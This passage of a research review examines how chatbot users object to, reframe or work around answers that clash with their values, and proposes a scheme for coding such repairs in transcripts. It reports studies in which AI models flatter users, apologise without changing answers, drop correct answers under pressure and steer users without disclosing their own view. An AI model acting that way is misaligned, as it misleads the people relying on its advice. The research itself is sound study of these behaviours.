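Fan and colleagues' interviewees often knew they could solve the problem by deleting a conversation or moving to another companion. One said they couldn't let go of the "beautiful memories", even though the companion's remarks still made them angry and heartbroken. A woman with few friends offline said that when her AI boyfriend said something discriminatory, it felt less like a system error than like betrayal by a friend.

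For the researchers, a conversation was useful only for what it produced. They could start again without losing anything they cared about, and they had reason to stop when a task took too long. One companion user made the same comparison, saying that starting a new conversation with GPT-4 has little impact, whereas erasing a companion's memory is very sad. Attachment therefore made starting over harder and gave users a reason to keep arguing.

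Recruitment accounts for some of the contrast. Fan and colleagues looked for people who had tried to correct a companion, which left out anyone who quit the app after the first insult. Users who are attached to a companion also sometimes pull away from it. Feng and colleagues interviewed one woman who repeatedly corrected a companion that kept choosing the wrong tools. She eventually lost patience and spent less time with it and more with another model. A second woman tried fixing the code and lowering her expectations, but her companion no longer resembled the personality she had known, and she stopped using it for a while.

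### Choosing not to engage

Some of the researchers saw leaving the chatbot alone as a way to act on their values. In the workshops, Arzberger and colleagues asked participants to choose images showing how they would like to deal with a model, and to add words for the actions involved. Participants chose words such as "guiding" and "clarifying", but also "enduring", "discarding", "burning" and "moving away".

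This was clearest in the group that wanted to work carefully with vulnerable people. One member compared using a chatbot to herding goats, which are less obedient than sheep. Light guidance is sometimes enough, the member said, but a few rogue answers can ruin the work, and the effort and risk are seldom worthwhile unless the task is highly specialised. Another group, concerned about the environmental impact of AI, talked about limiting their own use of it. One member proposed a daily limit, and another wanted a guide that would prompt people to consider whether the model was likely to be useful before they asked it anything.

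These were mostly ideas for the future, not things participants had recorded in their diaries. The images also came with labels, which may have suggested some of the words. Choosing for ethical reasons not to use a chatbot also differs from leaving a bad answer uncorrected because fixing it is too much trouble, and the diaries contain better evidence of the second.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) provides more direct evidence of people giving up a chatbot on principle. Ma, Zhang and colleagues analysed 3,984 social media posts about autistic people's experiences with ChatGPT. One user accepted that it could make life easier for autistic people who struggle with interacting, but had stopped using it because they considered AI harmful to society and the environment. They objected to the technology as a whole, so correcting a particular answer would not have resolved their objection.

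Another user relied on ChatGPT to write to other people until they couldn't send an email without it. They called this "the ultimate masking" (masking means suppressing autistic traits to fit in) and felt that the software was now dealing with people in their place. Each answer may have done exactly what they asked, but the clash came from the combined effect of many answers, which a follow-up message could hardly have repaired.

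The ChatGPT users studied by Noshin and colleagues withdrew from its flattery to different degrees. Some read past the compliments to reach the content. Others moved to a competing chatbot such as Grok, or kept ChatGPT for practical tasks and stopped discussing personal matters with it. Many had first tried custom instructions, which tell the model in advance how to behave. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned instructions or prompts to reduce flattery. Some users gave up on the instructions because they thought these made the model less intelligent.

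People may also avoid chatbots before any clash occurs. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), about why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, cites evidence that they may view AI more negatively than dominant groups do. It also describes research in which AI systems reproduced homophobic, transphobic or heteronormative patterns from their training data. Someone who expects a chatbot to assume their partner is of the opposite sex might reasonably choose not to ask it about their relationship.

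Fan and colleagues also question whether repair is always the right aim. If a user depends heavily on a companion and neglects other relationships, making the companion less prejudiced could leave that larger harm in place. They worry that developers could leave users to correct prejudices the developers should have dealt with themselves. The users best able to do this would be those with technical knowledge and emotional energy to spare.

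### Adapting to the model

Users can also change how they express themselves to get a better answer. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 users of AI tools in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 51.9% reported a cultural or linguistic problem. Most of these problems were not clearly value clashes. 29.0% said the tools misunderstood their accent or language, 21.2% mentioned a lack of cultural awareness, and 8.5% found the tools biased, judgemental or rude.

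According to Oyemike and colleagues, people respond to these clashes by rephrasing their requests, avoiding certain languages or dialects, or adopting a more Western tone. This may get them a more useful answer, but only by giving up a way of speaking that they might have wanted the model to respect. The request would then look ordinary in an interaction log.

The survey did not measure how many people adapted in this way, but it asked whether they checked answers against other sources. Of the people who had met wrong or poorly sourced answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the rest. People who had met cultural or linguistic problems were not clearly more likely to check than those who had not (86.0% against 82.7%). A search engine can expose a false claim but helps less with an answer that assumes a Western way of life. The respondents were mostly young and highly educated, and Oyemike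 and colleagues expect such problems to be worse for people with less English or less experience of AI.

Religious users sometimes object that a chatbot's answers are too comforting. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, one person argued that spiritual questions "aren't about getting comforting answers" and that the Bible tells people what they need to hear. Others warned that AI tends to reinforce what users already prefer. Responding to such a complaint with a more soothing answer would make the clash worse. These people were writing to other users in a forum, so the chatbot may never have received their objections.

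*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites focus groups in which disabled participants found model outputs subtly offensive and reductive. It also cites a study in which disabled people found models' explanations of ableism (prejudice against disabled people) "cold, calculated, and condescending". Neither finding covers what people did in response.

### Clashes that go unnoticed

People can respond only to clashes they notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. They largely failed to notice the sycophancy and often attributed differences between the chatbots to the task or to how they had phrased their requests. One participant said the less sycophantic chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted". The experiment was about problem-solving, not values,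 but its participants made the same kind of allowances for the chatbots that Garfinkel's students made for their counsellor.

Both field studies started from problems users had already recognised. Fan and colleagues found their interviewees through public complaints, and Arzberger and colleagues recruited theirs through personal academic networks. The interviewees also had to remember past conversations, some with companions they loved, and an hours-long argument is easier to remember than an answer they simply closed. The diaries reduced this problem because participants wrote down incidents as they happened. But keeping a diary of misalignments may itself lead people to look for them and record things they would otherwise have ignored.

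## How models respond when users object

Suppose the user caring for her mother replies, "That is not how I see it. Looking after her is my duty, so plan on her staying here." The model's next answer could have any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the next answer might look like |
|---|---|
| The model changes the substance | A weekly plan for care at home, with no talk of getting her life back |
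| It apologises and repeats itself | "You're right, I'm sorry", followed by another list of care homes |
| It gives way without reason | A plan for care at home that drops an earlier warning about leaving her mother alone at night, though the user never dealt with the warning |
| It holds its position | The same advice, with an explanation of why the model still gives it |

A model that holds its position is unhelpful if the user has only told it what matters to her, but it may be right to do so if her plan would endanger her mother. Most of the evidence on how models respond to objections comes from factual corrections and scripted objections. A few studies cover moral questions and personal advice, which are closer to value clashes.

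### Apologies without changes

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used conversation analysis to design several kinds of objection. They asked 14 models 210 questions and responded to each answer with scripted objections, such as "That's completely false" for a fact or "That advice could cause real harm" for advice. One of the 14, Llama 3.3 70B, then classified all 32,340 replies, including its own. The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%.

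The models often apologised without changing their claim. They apologised in 33% of replies and kept the original claim in 59% of those, or about one reply in five overall. They apologised more often when objections were stronger, in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

Apologies may also keep people talking. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of students' continued engagement. But some apologies introduced a corrected answer, and students may have been responding to the correction.

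Of the scripted objections, the one about harm is the closest to a value correction. When users raised it, GPT-5.2 kept its advice 24.5 percentage points less often than its own average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its advice 19.9 points more often than its own average. But a harm objection is not the same as a value correction, since a user who sees care as a duty may object to a care home without claiming that it would harm her mother.

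The scripted objections also didn't depend on what each answer said, whereas real users object selectively. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed, whether or not the assistant was correct. A model playing the user objected mainly to wrong answers.

When Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, criticised chatbots for writing harmful messages, the chatbots acknowledged the problem. But in new conversations, 96% to 100% of the same prompts produced harmful messages again. Similarly, the companion that made discriminatory remarks did so again on a new account.

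### Who has to notice the problem

In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue that chatbots depend on users to do the repairing. They told ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot assumed the violin had broken and did not ask which object they meant.

They then tried several follow-up messages. When they wrote that they had meant the bottle, not the violin, the chatbot apologised and described the accident correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, it apologised again but described someone dropping a bottle. When they mentioned the glass without objecting, it gave advice about broken glass and never acknowledged its earlier mistake.

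In another exchange, the chatbot wrongly said that 9791 was not a prime number. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said the number was prime. When asked whether it was now sure, it apologised and returned to its wrong answer. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot was following the direction the user's questions implied. On their account, it can take part in a repair without understanding what the repair is about, and whether it succeeds depends on how the user words the correction.

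A few exchanges with an old model can't show whether chatbots understand anything. The point about who does the repairing is easier to defend and applies especially well to values. A model can recheck a sum without help, but if a request for a care plan doesn't indicate that the user regards care as a duty, the model has to ask or wait for her to object.

### Stubborn models and pliable ones

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested repair on a much larger scale in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* They gave five models 2,511 solvable maths questions and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as a puzzle with minus six crayons in each row. The models answered 85% to 98% of the solvable questions correctly but recognised only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones. They usually gave a number for the rest, although many of these wrong answers mentioned that something was odd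 about the question.

The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct, or suggested a wrong answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?" The table shows the results for the solvable questions, with ranges covering the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
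| GPT-4o | 99% to 100% | About 5% to 10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% to 100% | About 5% to 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12% to 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% to 92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57% to 69% | 62% to 70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 fixed most of its mistakes but also abandoned at least three in ten of its correct answers. The correction figures are less certain for the more accurate models because they made few mistakes. Claude, for example, got only about 50 solvable questions wrong.

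Claude was much easier to sway on the unsolvable questions. When the researchers asked only whether it was sure, it corrected between a third and a half of its wrong answers. When they suggested 36 as the answer, it corrected 13% and replaced another 39% with a new wrong answer. GPT-4o showed no tendency to accept 36, so a user who has learned to correct one model may get a very different response from another.

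### Why maths is an imperfect guide to values

Lachenmaier and colleagues chose maths because it has right answers, which let them judge whether a model was right to change its answer. Nobody can mark "Looking after her is my duty" right or wrong in the same way. The user is the best authority on what she values, so a model may be right to change its plan as soon as she objects. Her objection also gives the model new information, which "Are you sure?" does not.

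Models also seem to respond differently to moral pressure than to factual pressure. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a different point on the scale. The models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards that point when it was one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more steps away. This pattern did not appear with a small set of factual questions.

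If this applies to chat, a user who asks for a few more days of care at home could be more persuasive than one who rejects care homes altogether. But the experiment used arguments about abstract dilemmas, not a person's account of her own life, which ought to count for more.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine mostly older models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models followed this pressure more often when it favoured the correct answer (40%) than when it favoured a wrong one (32%). On moral questions, they followed it 37% of the time in both cases. But before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, about chance. Models that could not identify the key's answers on their own would be unlikely to distinguish pressure towards those answers from pressure away from them.

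### Moral verdicts under pressure from other models

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied disputes closer to everyday life. They chose the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs of models then debated for up to four rounds about who was to blame. The pressure to change a verdict came from the other model, so no user's values were involved.

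When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 28% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 33% to 41%.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 was easy to influence before it gave a verdict but hard to persuade to change it afterward.

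When a user objects to an answer, the model has already taken a position. With a model like GPT-4.1, she might get a better answer by starting a new chat with "My mother will be living with me". Nobody in this study tested that, and all three models have since been replaced.

### How Claude treats the values users express

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how Claude had treated the user's values in each one.

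| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support: builds on them enthusiastically | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support: works within them | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral: recognises them without taking sides | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing: accepts the concern but offers another perspective | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance: subtly introduces other values | 2.4% | 4% |
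| Strong resistance: promotes opposing values or refuses | 3.0% | 5% |

The remaining conversations had no clear values to respond to. "Reframing" here means Claude reframing the user's view, not the user trying to get a different answer. It was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships, such as when a user stressed self-improvement and Claude responded with emotional validation.

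Huang and colleagues found that Claude supported users' values about eight times as often as it resisted them. This ratio does not measure how Claude handles value corrections, because people who mention a value usually aren't objecting to anything. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit content. The researchers also used a model from the same family as Claude to classify its responses, which they acknowledge could bias the results.

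They also found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed one. They left open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic.

### Respect and sycophancy can look the same

Sycophancy means agreeing with someone in order to please them. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition for chatbots is favoring answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a number is prime, but not for questions about values, such as what a user feels is their duty.

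*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in a way that can also cover values. The definition requires the user to express a belief, preference or view of themselves, and the model to go along with it at the expense of independent judgement or a correction the user needed, so warmth or genuine agreement alone does not qualify.

This definition also doesn't require proof that a model is trying to please anyone. Training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that approval may not drive it in the moment. They told four current models either that the user would see their answers or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false claims about equally often in both cases.

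Suppose the model replies to the carer, "You're right, and I'm sorry. Here is a week with your mother at home." The same reply could come from a model that has rebuilt the plan around her view of care as a duty, or from one that responds in a similar way to any objection.

Her message also combines a value with an instruction. *Pander Score* (2026) warns against confusing deference to a user's beliefs with carrying out a task. A model can plan a week at home without endorsing the idea that children must look after their parents.

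The transcript can help a reader tell a respectful plan from a sycophantic one if it contains facts that do not depend on the user's values. If she mentioned earlier that her mother wanders at night and that she works night shifts, a respectful plan would keep her mother at home and arrange for someone to be there, whereas a sycophantic plan might leave out the danger because the user seemed annoyed. Without such facts, a reader has little basis for telling the two apart.

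Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user did not. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

The classifier checked, among other criteria, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged. This test makes sense when Claude has declared someone's partner guilty after hearing one side of the story. But if a religious user objects to secular advice and Claude offers new advice based on the user's faith, the same test could count respect as sycophancy. This may partly explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality. Anthropic's newer models did better. In difficult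 conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

One test is to keep the facts the same and change the user's values. A researcher could tell a model about a mother who wanders at night, first as a user who wants to keep her at home and then as one who wants to move her to a care home. The two plans should differ, but both should mention the wandering. If the warning appears only for the user who wants a care home, the model is adjusting the facts to suit the user's preference.

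Another test is to give the model both sides of one dispute. Suppose the carer's sister wants their mother to move into a home, and each sister separately asks who is being unreasonable. If the model tells each sister that the other is, it has flattered at least one of them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the model sided with the person telling the story in both versions about 45% of the time. Further training made its verdicts more direct but hardly changed this.

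In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions without giving them a user's view, then posed as users leaning each way and asked for help. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both avoided a verdict in about 88% of replies, apparently for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet 5 on only 4%.

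Ministral 14B followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier using its internal activity could identify the side it had chosen for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A model can therefore follow a user without sharing the user's view, which may be the respectful choice on a question of values.

The opposite problem is a model that steers the user without saying so. Of the replies that argued against the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view. For example, a plan for care at home could look cooperative while making every option except a care home sound exhausting.

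It also matters whether a model responds more to good reasons than to bare insistence. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted answers suggested by a credible source much less often (27% against 98%). Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. If a test rewards only standing firm, a model that also ignores the carer when she explains what she values could therefore score well.

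## How to code a transcript for repair, reframing and workarounds

To code a transcript, a researcher gives each relevant part a label from a fixed list, so that others can check and count the labels. For value clashes, the labels must cover what the user treated as trouble, what kind of trouble it was, what the user did about it and how the model responded. The four-step procedure below, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines parts of several published schemes with some new rules.

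### What the published schemes offer

In *Negotiating shared understanding*, Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025) review two decades of protocols for coding repair, including one of their own, a tree of yes-or-no questions that coders apply to every turn. The researchers spent about twelve hours choosing and analysing four examples by discussion, but coding the same four with the tree takes less than an hour, including instruction. They also tested the tree on 76 examples published by conversation analysts, and it put 75% of the repairs in the same category as the published analysis.

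The tree records who starts a repair, who finishes it and where, but not what the repair is for. Healey and colleagues explain that a repair's function depends more on context than its form does, so rules for coding function are harder to write. This is a serious gap when studying clashes over values, because the form of a message like "Try that again" doesn't show what the user objects to.

*A coding scheme for other-initiated repair across languages* (Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield, 2016) comes a little closer to capturing clashes over values. Coders identify the trouble source, the turn that signals a problem, and the turn that offers a solution. They also note whether the signal does something else, such as disagreeing with or challenging the speaker. But a dispute about who directed a film would get the same code as a moral objection. Many of the other codes, such as those for gaze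 and eyebrow movements, don't apply to text chats.

Stevens, Korus-Du and Boden built their scheme for chatbots. For their 2025 preprint *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, they examined 21 transcripts of people using models at work. They list six things that initiate repair: errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualization. They also distinguish three repair processes: incremental, grounding and validating.

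This taxonomy covers indirect moves, including what the paper calls strategic reframings, and repairs by the chatbot as well as the user. The paper also argues that repair is an ordinary part of working with a model and not merely a reaction to its failures. That fits clashes over values, since a user may only realise what matters to her when she reads an answer that ignores it. But none of the six initiators is specific to values, so the carer's objection and a complaint about bullet points could both count as a dissatisfaction.

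### Before labelling anything

Dingemanse and colleagues advise coding continuous stretches of conversation rather than hand-picked moments. Coders should collect possible cases liberally, because it is easier to exclude a case later than to find one they missed. They should then label cautiously, using "can't tell" when they cannot defend a label with evidence from the interaction.

Coders should also label the user's message before they read the model's reply, so that the reply doesn't influence the label. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 public accounts of people building software with AI and asked which corrections the system acted on. To avoid circular reasoning, Sato defined the properties of a correction without reference to its success. But the accounts described the correction and its result in the same passage, so, as Sato acknowledges, the analysts already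 knew the result when they applied the definitions. With a chat transcript, a coder can avoid this by covering the next answer.

This departs from normal practice in conversation analysis. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) describes the "next-turn proof procedure", in which analysts check their reading of a turn against how the other person's next turn shows they understood it. Pütz and Esposito argued that a chatbot can take part in a repair without understanding it, so its reply is poor evidence of what the user meant. The user's next message is better evidence. If the model responds to "Try that again" with a shorter list of care homes, and the user writes "No, I want her here with me", the length was not the only problem. The coder can then revise the earlier label and keep a note of the original.

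### Step 1: Find the trouble source

The decision rule is to mark the words in an earlier turn that the user treats as needing to change. If the user doesn't treat any words that way, the coder writes "none shown" but still goes through step 2, because the user may give a reason that reveals the kind of trouble.

The trouble source may be several turns before the start of the repair. Dingemanse and colleagues cite a finding that in English conversation something comes between the two in nearly a quarter of cases. The trouble source may also be in the user's own request, as when asking for "home care" produces a list of care homes.

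An objection like "You haven't asked what she wants" is hard to code because it targets something the answer left out, so there are no words to mark. Dingemanse and colleagues use the code "external" for repairs that target something the speaker did not express. A coder can mark the whole answer as the trouble source and add the label "omission". Omissions deserve their own label because a chatbot can offend by ignoring what a user cares about as well as by contradicting it.

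### Step 2: Decide what kind of trouble it is

| Label | What the user's words show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim is false | "That home closed last year" |
| Stylistic | The wording, length or layout is wrong | "Shorter, and no bullet points" |
| Misunderstanding | The model answered a different request | "No, I mean someone who comes to our house" |
| Value clash | The answer conflicts with something the user considers important in life | "I owe her this, so stop calling it a burden" |

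Coders should use a label only if they can point to words of the user's that support it. A coder's own offense at an answer is not evidence that the user was offended. If the user's words support two labels, coders should use both. If the words don't settle the matter, they should use "can't tell".

"Make it less preachy" is hard to code. The user may want the same advice in a lighter tone, or may object to a chatbot passing moral judgement on how she treats her mother. If the message appears on its own, coders should label it "can't tell" and note that the choice is between style and values. If she adds "it's for a leaflet", that supports the stylistic label, while "I don't need lessons in how to love my mother" supports a value clash.

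A user's anger doesn't settle which label to use either. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, identified 24 conversations in which users confronted ChatGPT about errors and analysed six of them in detail. The title comes from a user who had received a series of wrong links for a laptop. That user was complaining about poor service and objected only to the factual error. In another conversation about a link, the user suggested the chatbot might have deceived them, and Erdal classes this as a complaint about moral misconduct. That exchange should get two labels, factual and value clash, because the user objected to both the error and what they saw as dishonesty.

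### Step 3: Label the move

**Decision rule:** Answer these questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Does the user tell the model that something in its answer must change? This is a repair.
2. Does the user ask for a new answer on different terms, or in a different role or setting? This is a reframing.
3. Does the record show the user getting the result another way, for instance by regenerating the answer or editing the text? This is a workaround.

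If all three answers are no, the user has carried on. A repair or reframing counts as a value correction only if the label from step 2 is "value clash".

Many mixed messages can be coded by whichever move comes first. "No. Suppose she lives with us" is a repair because the user rejects the answer before changing the terms. *Coding Social Interaction* (Clayman and Heritage, 2025) identifies compound cases like this as a general problem for coding, so the reframing is worth recording as a second label.

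Most of the seven strategies that Fan and colleagues found among companion users fit this scheme. Reasoning with a companion, persuading it gently and getting angry with it are all repairs. Changing a character's settings is reframing, because the user gives the companion a new role to answer from. Backtracking, regenerating and rewriting are workarounds. Stepping out of the role-play can be a repair if the user asks the companion not to repeat a remark, or a reframing if the user only hints at a change in the story. Giving a low score needs a separate label, "report to the developer", because the companion receives no feedback from it during the conversation, even when the user includes detailed reasons.

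Coding is hard when the user opens a new chat and types, "My mother lives with me. Plan the week." The request has changed, but the user has abandoned the earlier conversation without telling the model anything about its answer. The best label is workaround, with a note that the request changed. A coder who sees only the new chat would take its first message for an ordinary request. Sato found a similar abandon-and-restart pattern among people building software. One beginner rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken.

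Some changes are too slight to label. Healey and colleagues discuss "embedded corrections", in which a speaker replaces someone else's word without signalling a problem. If the model writes "the patient" and the user's next question is about "Mum", the coder should record no move, because the user may be correcting the model or just using her usual word.

### Step 4: Label the outcome

The coder ignores any apology, compares the substance of the model's next answer with what the user wanted changed, and assigns one of the four outcomes: the model changes the substance, apologises and repeats itself, gives way without reason, or holds its position. The coder separately records whether the user accepts the new answer, objects again or leaves.

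Sato likewise separates the system's response from the user's verdict on it. A user may be dissatisfied even when the model did exactly what she asked, and a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

Some corrections are much easier to score than others. Sato calls a correction checkable if it states a condition for judging the next output without asking the user anything more. "Plan on her staying here" is checkable, but "That is not how I see it" is not. In four contrasts among Sato's cases, the system acted at once on the checkable corrections. The sample is small and limited to software, but it suggests that users who object without saying what they want may get less from the model. Coders will also find it harder to agree on whether the model did what those users wanted.

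A case is hard to code when the model plans a week of care at home but three answers later suggests a care home again, "so you can have some freedom". Similarly, in one of Sato's cases, the system adopted a correction and dropped it in a later version. A coder should therefore label the outcome twice, once at the next answer and once at the end of the conversation.

### The care-home conversation, coded

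The table codes three ways the carer might respond to "so you can get your life back". The model's replies are invented too.

| | She objects | She changes the terms | She leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | Types "That is not how I see it" | Types "Suppose she lives with us. Plan the week" | Closes the window and writes the plan alone |
| 1. Trouble source | "so you can get your life back" | None shown | None shown |
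| 2. Kind of trouble | Value clash | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| 3. Move | Repair | Reframing | None visible |
| Model's next answer | Apologises, then lists more care homes | Gives a weekly plan for care at home | None |
| 4. Outcome | Apologises and repeats itself | Changes the substance | None |
| Value correction? | Yes | Not shown | No |

The labels for her objection need justifying because "that" could refer to the whole answer. But she rejects a way of seeing things rather than a fact, and the clearest candidate is the idea that caring for her mother has kept her from having a life of her own. If she had added "Looking after her is my duty", there would be little doubt about the labels.

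In all three cases, the carer responds to the same value clash, but the coder finds only one value correction. The reframing would also count if she had given a reason, as in "Suppose she lives with us, because that's how our family does things". If she had kept a diary or given an interview, the coder could label her departure a workaround for a value clash, but the evidence would be her own account, not the transcript.

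Cautious coding therefore gives a minimum count of value corrections. A researcher should also report how many repairs and reframings they coded "can't tell", because some of those will be value corrections that the user didn't explain.

### Checking whether two coders agree

Two people should code the same material independently, because a label is of little use if it depends on who applies it. For example, both coders might read the same 200 follow-up messages and decide whether each one is a value correction.

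| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A says yes** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Coder A says no** | 8 | 174 | 182 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 186 of the 200 messages, or 93%, but most of that agreement is on messages that obviously aren't value corrections. A coder who marked every message "no" without reading it would still agree with coder B 90% of the time.

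Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the coders' agreement with what they would reach by chance. Coder A says yes to 9% of messages and coder B to 10%. If they handed out those labels at random, both would say yes to 0.9% of messages (0.09 × 0.10) and both would say no to 81.9% (0.91 × 0.90), for a total of 82.8%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

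κ = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.102 / 0.172 ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Healey and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Kappa for their own yes-or-no tree averaged 0.76.

Kappa is lower here because value corrections are rare. If the coders had still disagreed on 14 messages but had agreed on yes for half of the other 186 and no for the other half, kappa would be about 0.86. In the table, at least one coder said yes to 26 messages, but both said yes to only 12. Value corrections therefore make up 6% of the messages if both coders must say yes, or 13% if one is enough.

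The coders should discuss the 14 disagreements, rewrite the rules that caused them and test the new rules on fresh messages. Standard kappa is designed for items with exactly one label. Step 2 allows several, so researchers should calculate kappa separately for each label as a yes-or-no decision. They should make the same checks when a model does the labelling.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are right, because two coders can make the same mistake. Healey and colleagues could compare their tree with published expert analyses, but no such analyses exist for value clashes. The nearest substitute is to ask users what they meant, preferably soon after the conversation.

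### Does counting strip out what matters?

Some conversation analysts object to coding altogether because it discards the context that gives a turn its meaning. In *Analyzing single episodes of interaction*, Schegloff recalls finding a rule about telephone conversations that fit 499 of 500 cases. Most social scientists would have been very pleased with that result, but he wanted to know how the people in the remaining call had also managed to start a conversation. The answer led him to a different account that covered all 500.

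In *CA and its heresies*, Macbeth argues that coding relies on the everyday understanding it is supposed to replace. In one study he criticises, coders agreed closely on where a speaker's turn could be heard as complete. Macbeth attributes this entirely to their command of Dutch. He draws on Garfinkel, who found that coders relied on what they already knew about the activities they were meant to describe.

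This criticism applies especially to values. Two coders who both see caring for a parent as a burden may see nothing wrong with "get your life back". They might then both label the carer's reply "can't tell", and their shared assumption would count as agreement. A team should therefore include coders who know the users' communities and values, and examine disagreements between coders closely before settling on one label.

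However, conversation analysts also make claims about frequency. Schegloff and colleagues wrote that listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, a claim that can be tested by counting. Later counts supported their view that people repair their own talk more often than other people's, according to Healey and colleagues. The counts also showed that the mix of repairs differs between everyday conversation and talk about a set task, which the original account did not explain. Kendrick (2015) points out that Schegloff himself used numbers in some of his later work on repair.

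Macbeth replies that conversation analysis has its own questions, which don't include how ways of talking relate to things like age or gender. That may be a fair description of the field, but close analysis of a few excerpts can't show whether users correct value clashes more often than they work around them.

Researchers also need to decide what to divide their counts by. Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, examined the numerator, the denominator and the domain the data come from. For value corrections, the numerator is the number of messages with that label. Dividing it by the number of follow-up messages shows how common value corrections are in chat. To learn how often users object when an answer offends them, a researcher would have to divide by the number of offensive answers, including those users didn't object to, but can't get that number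 from a transcript. The domain matters too, since a rate from companion chats may be a poor guide to the rate for research assistants.

In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) defend coding provided it follows what the participants themselves treat as relevant. The rule in step 2 is meant to meet this condition by requiring that the user's own words support each label. Researchers can make the support easy to check by publishing those words beside the label, with the user's permission and identifying details removed.

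## How to find value corrections in chat logs, and what the logs leave out

Repairs and reframings appear in chat logs, and a researcher can recognise some of them as value corrections when the user explains the objection. Most workarounds leave no trace in the logs. Logs are therefore a good source of examples, but researchers can't use them alone to measure how often chatbots' answers clash with users' values.

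### Who is in the public logs

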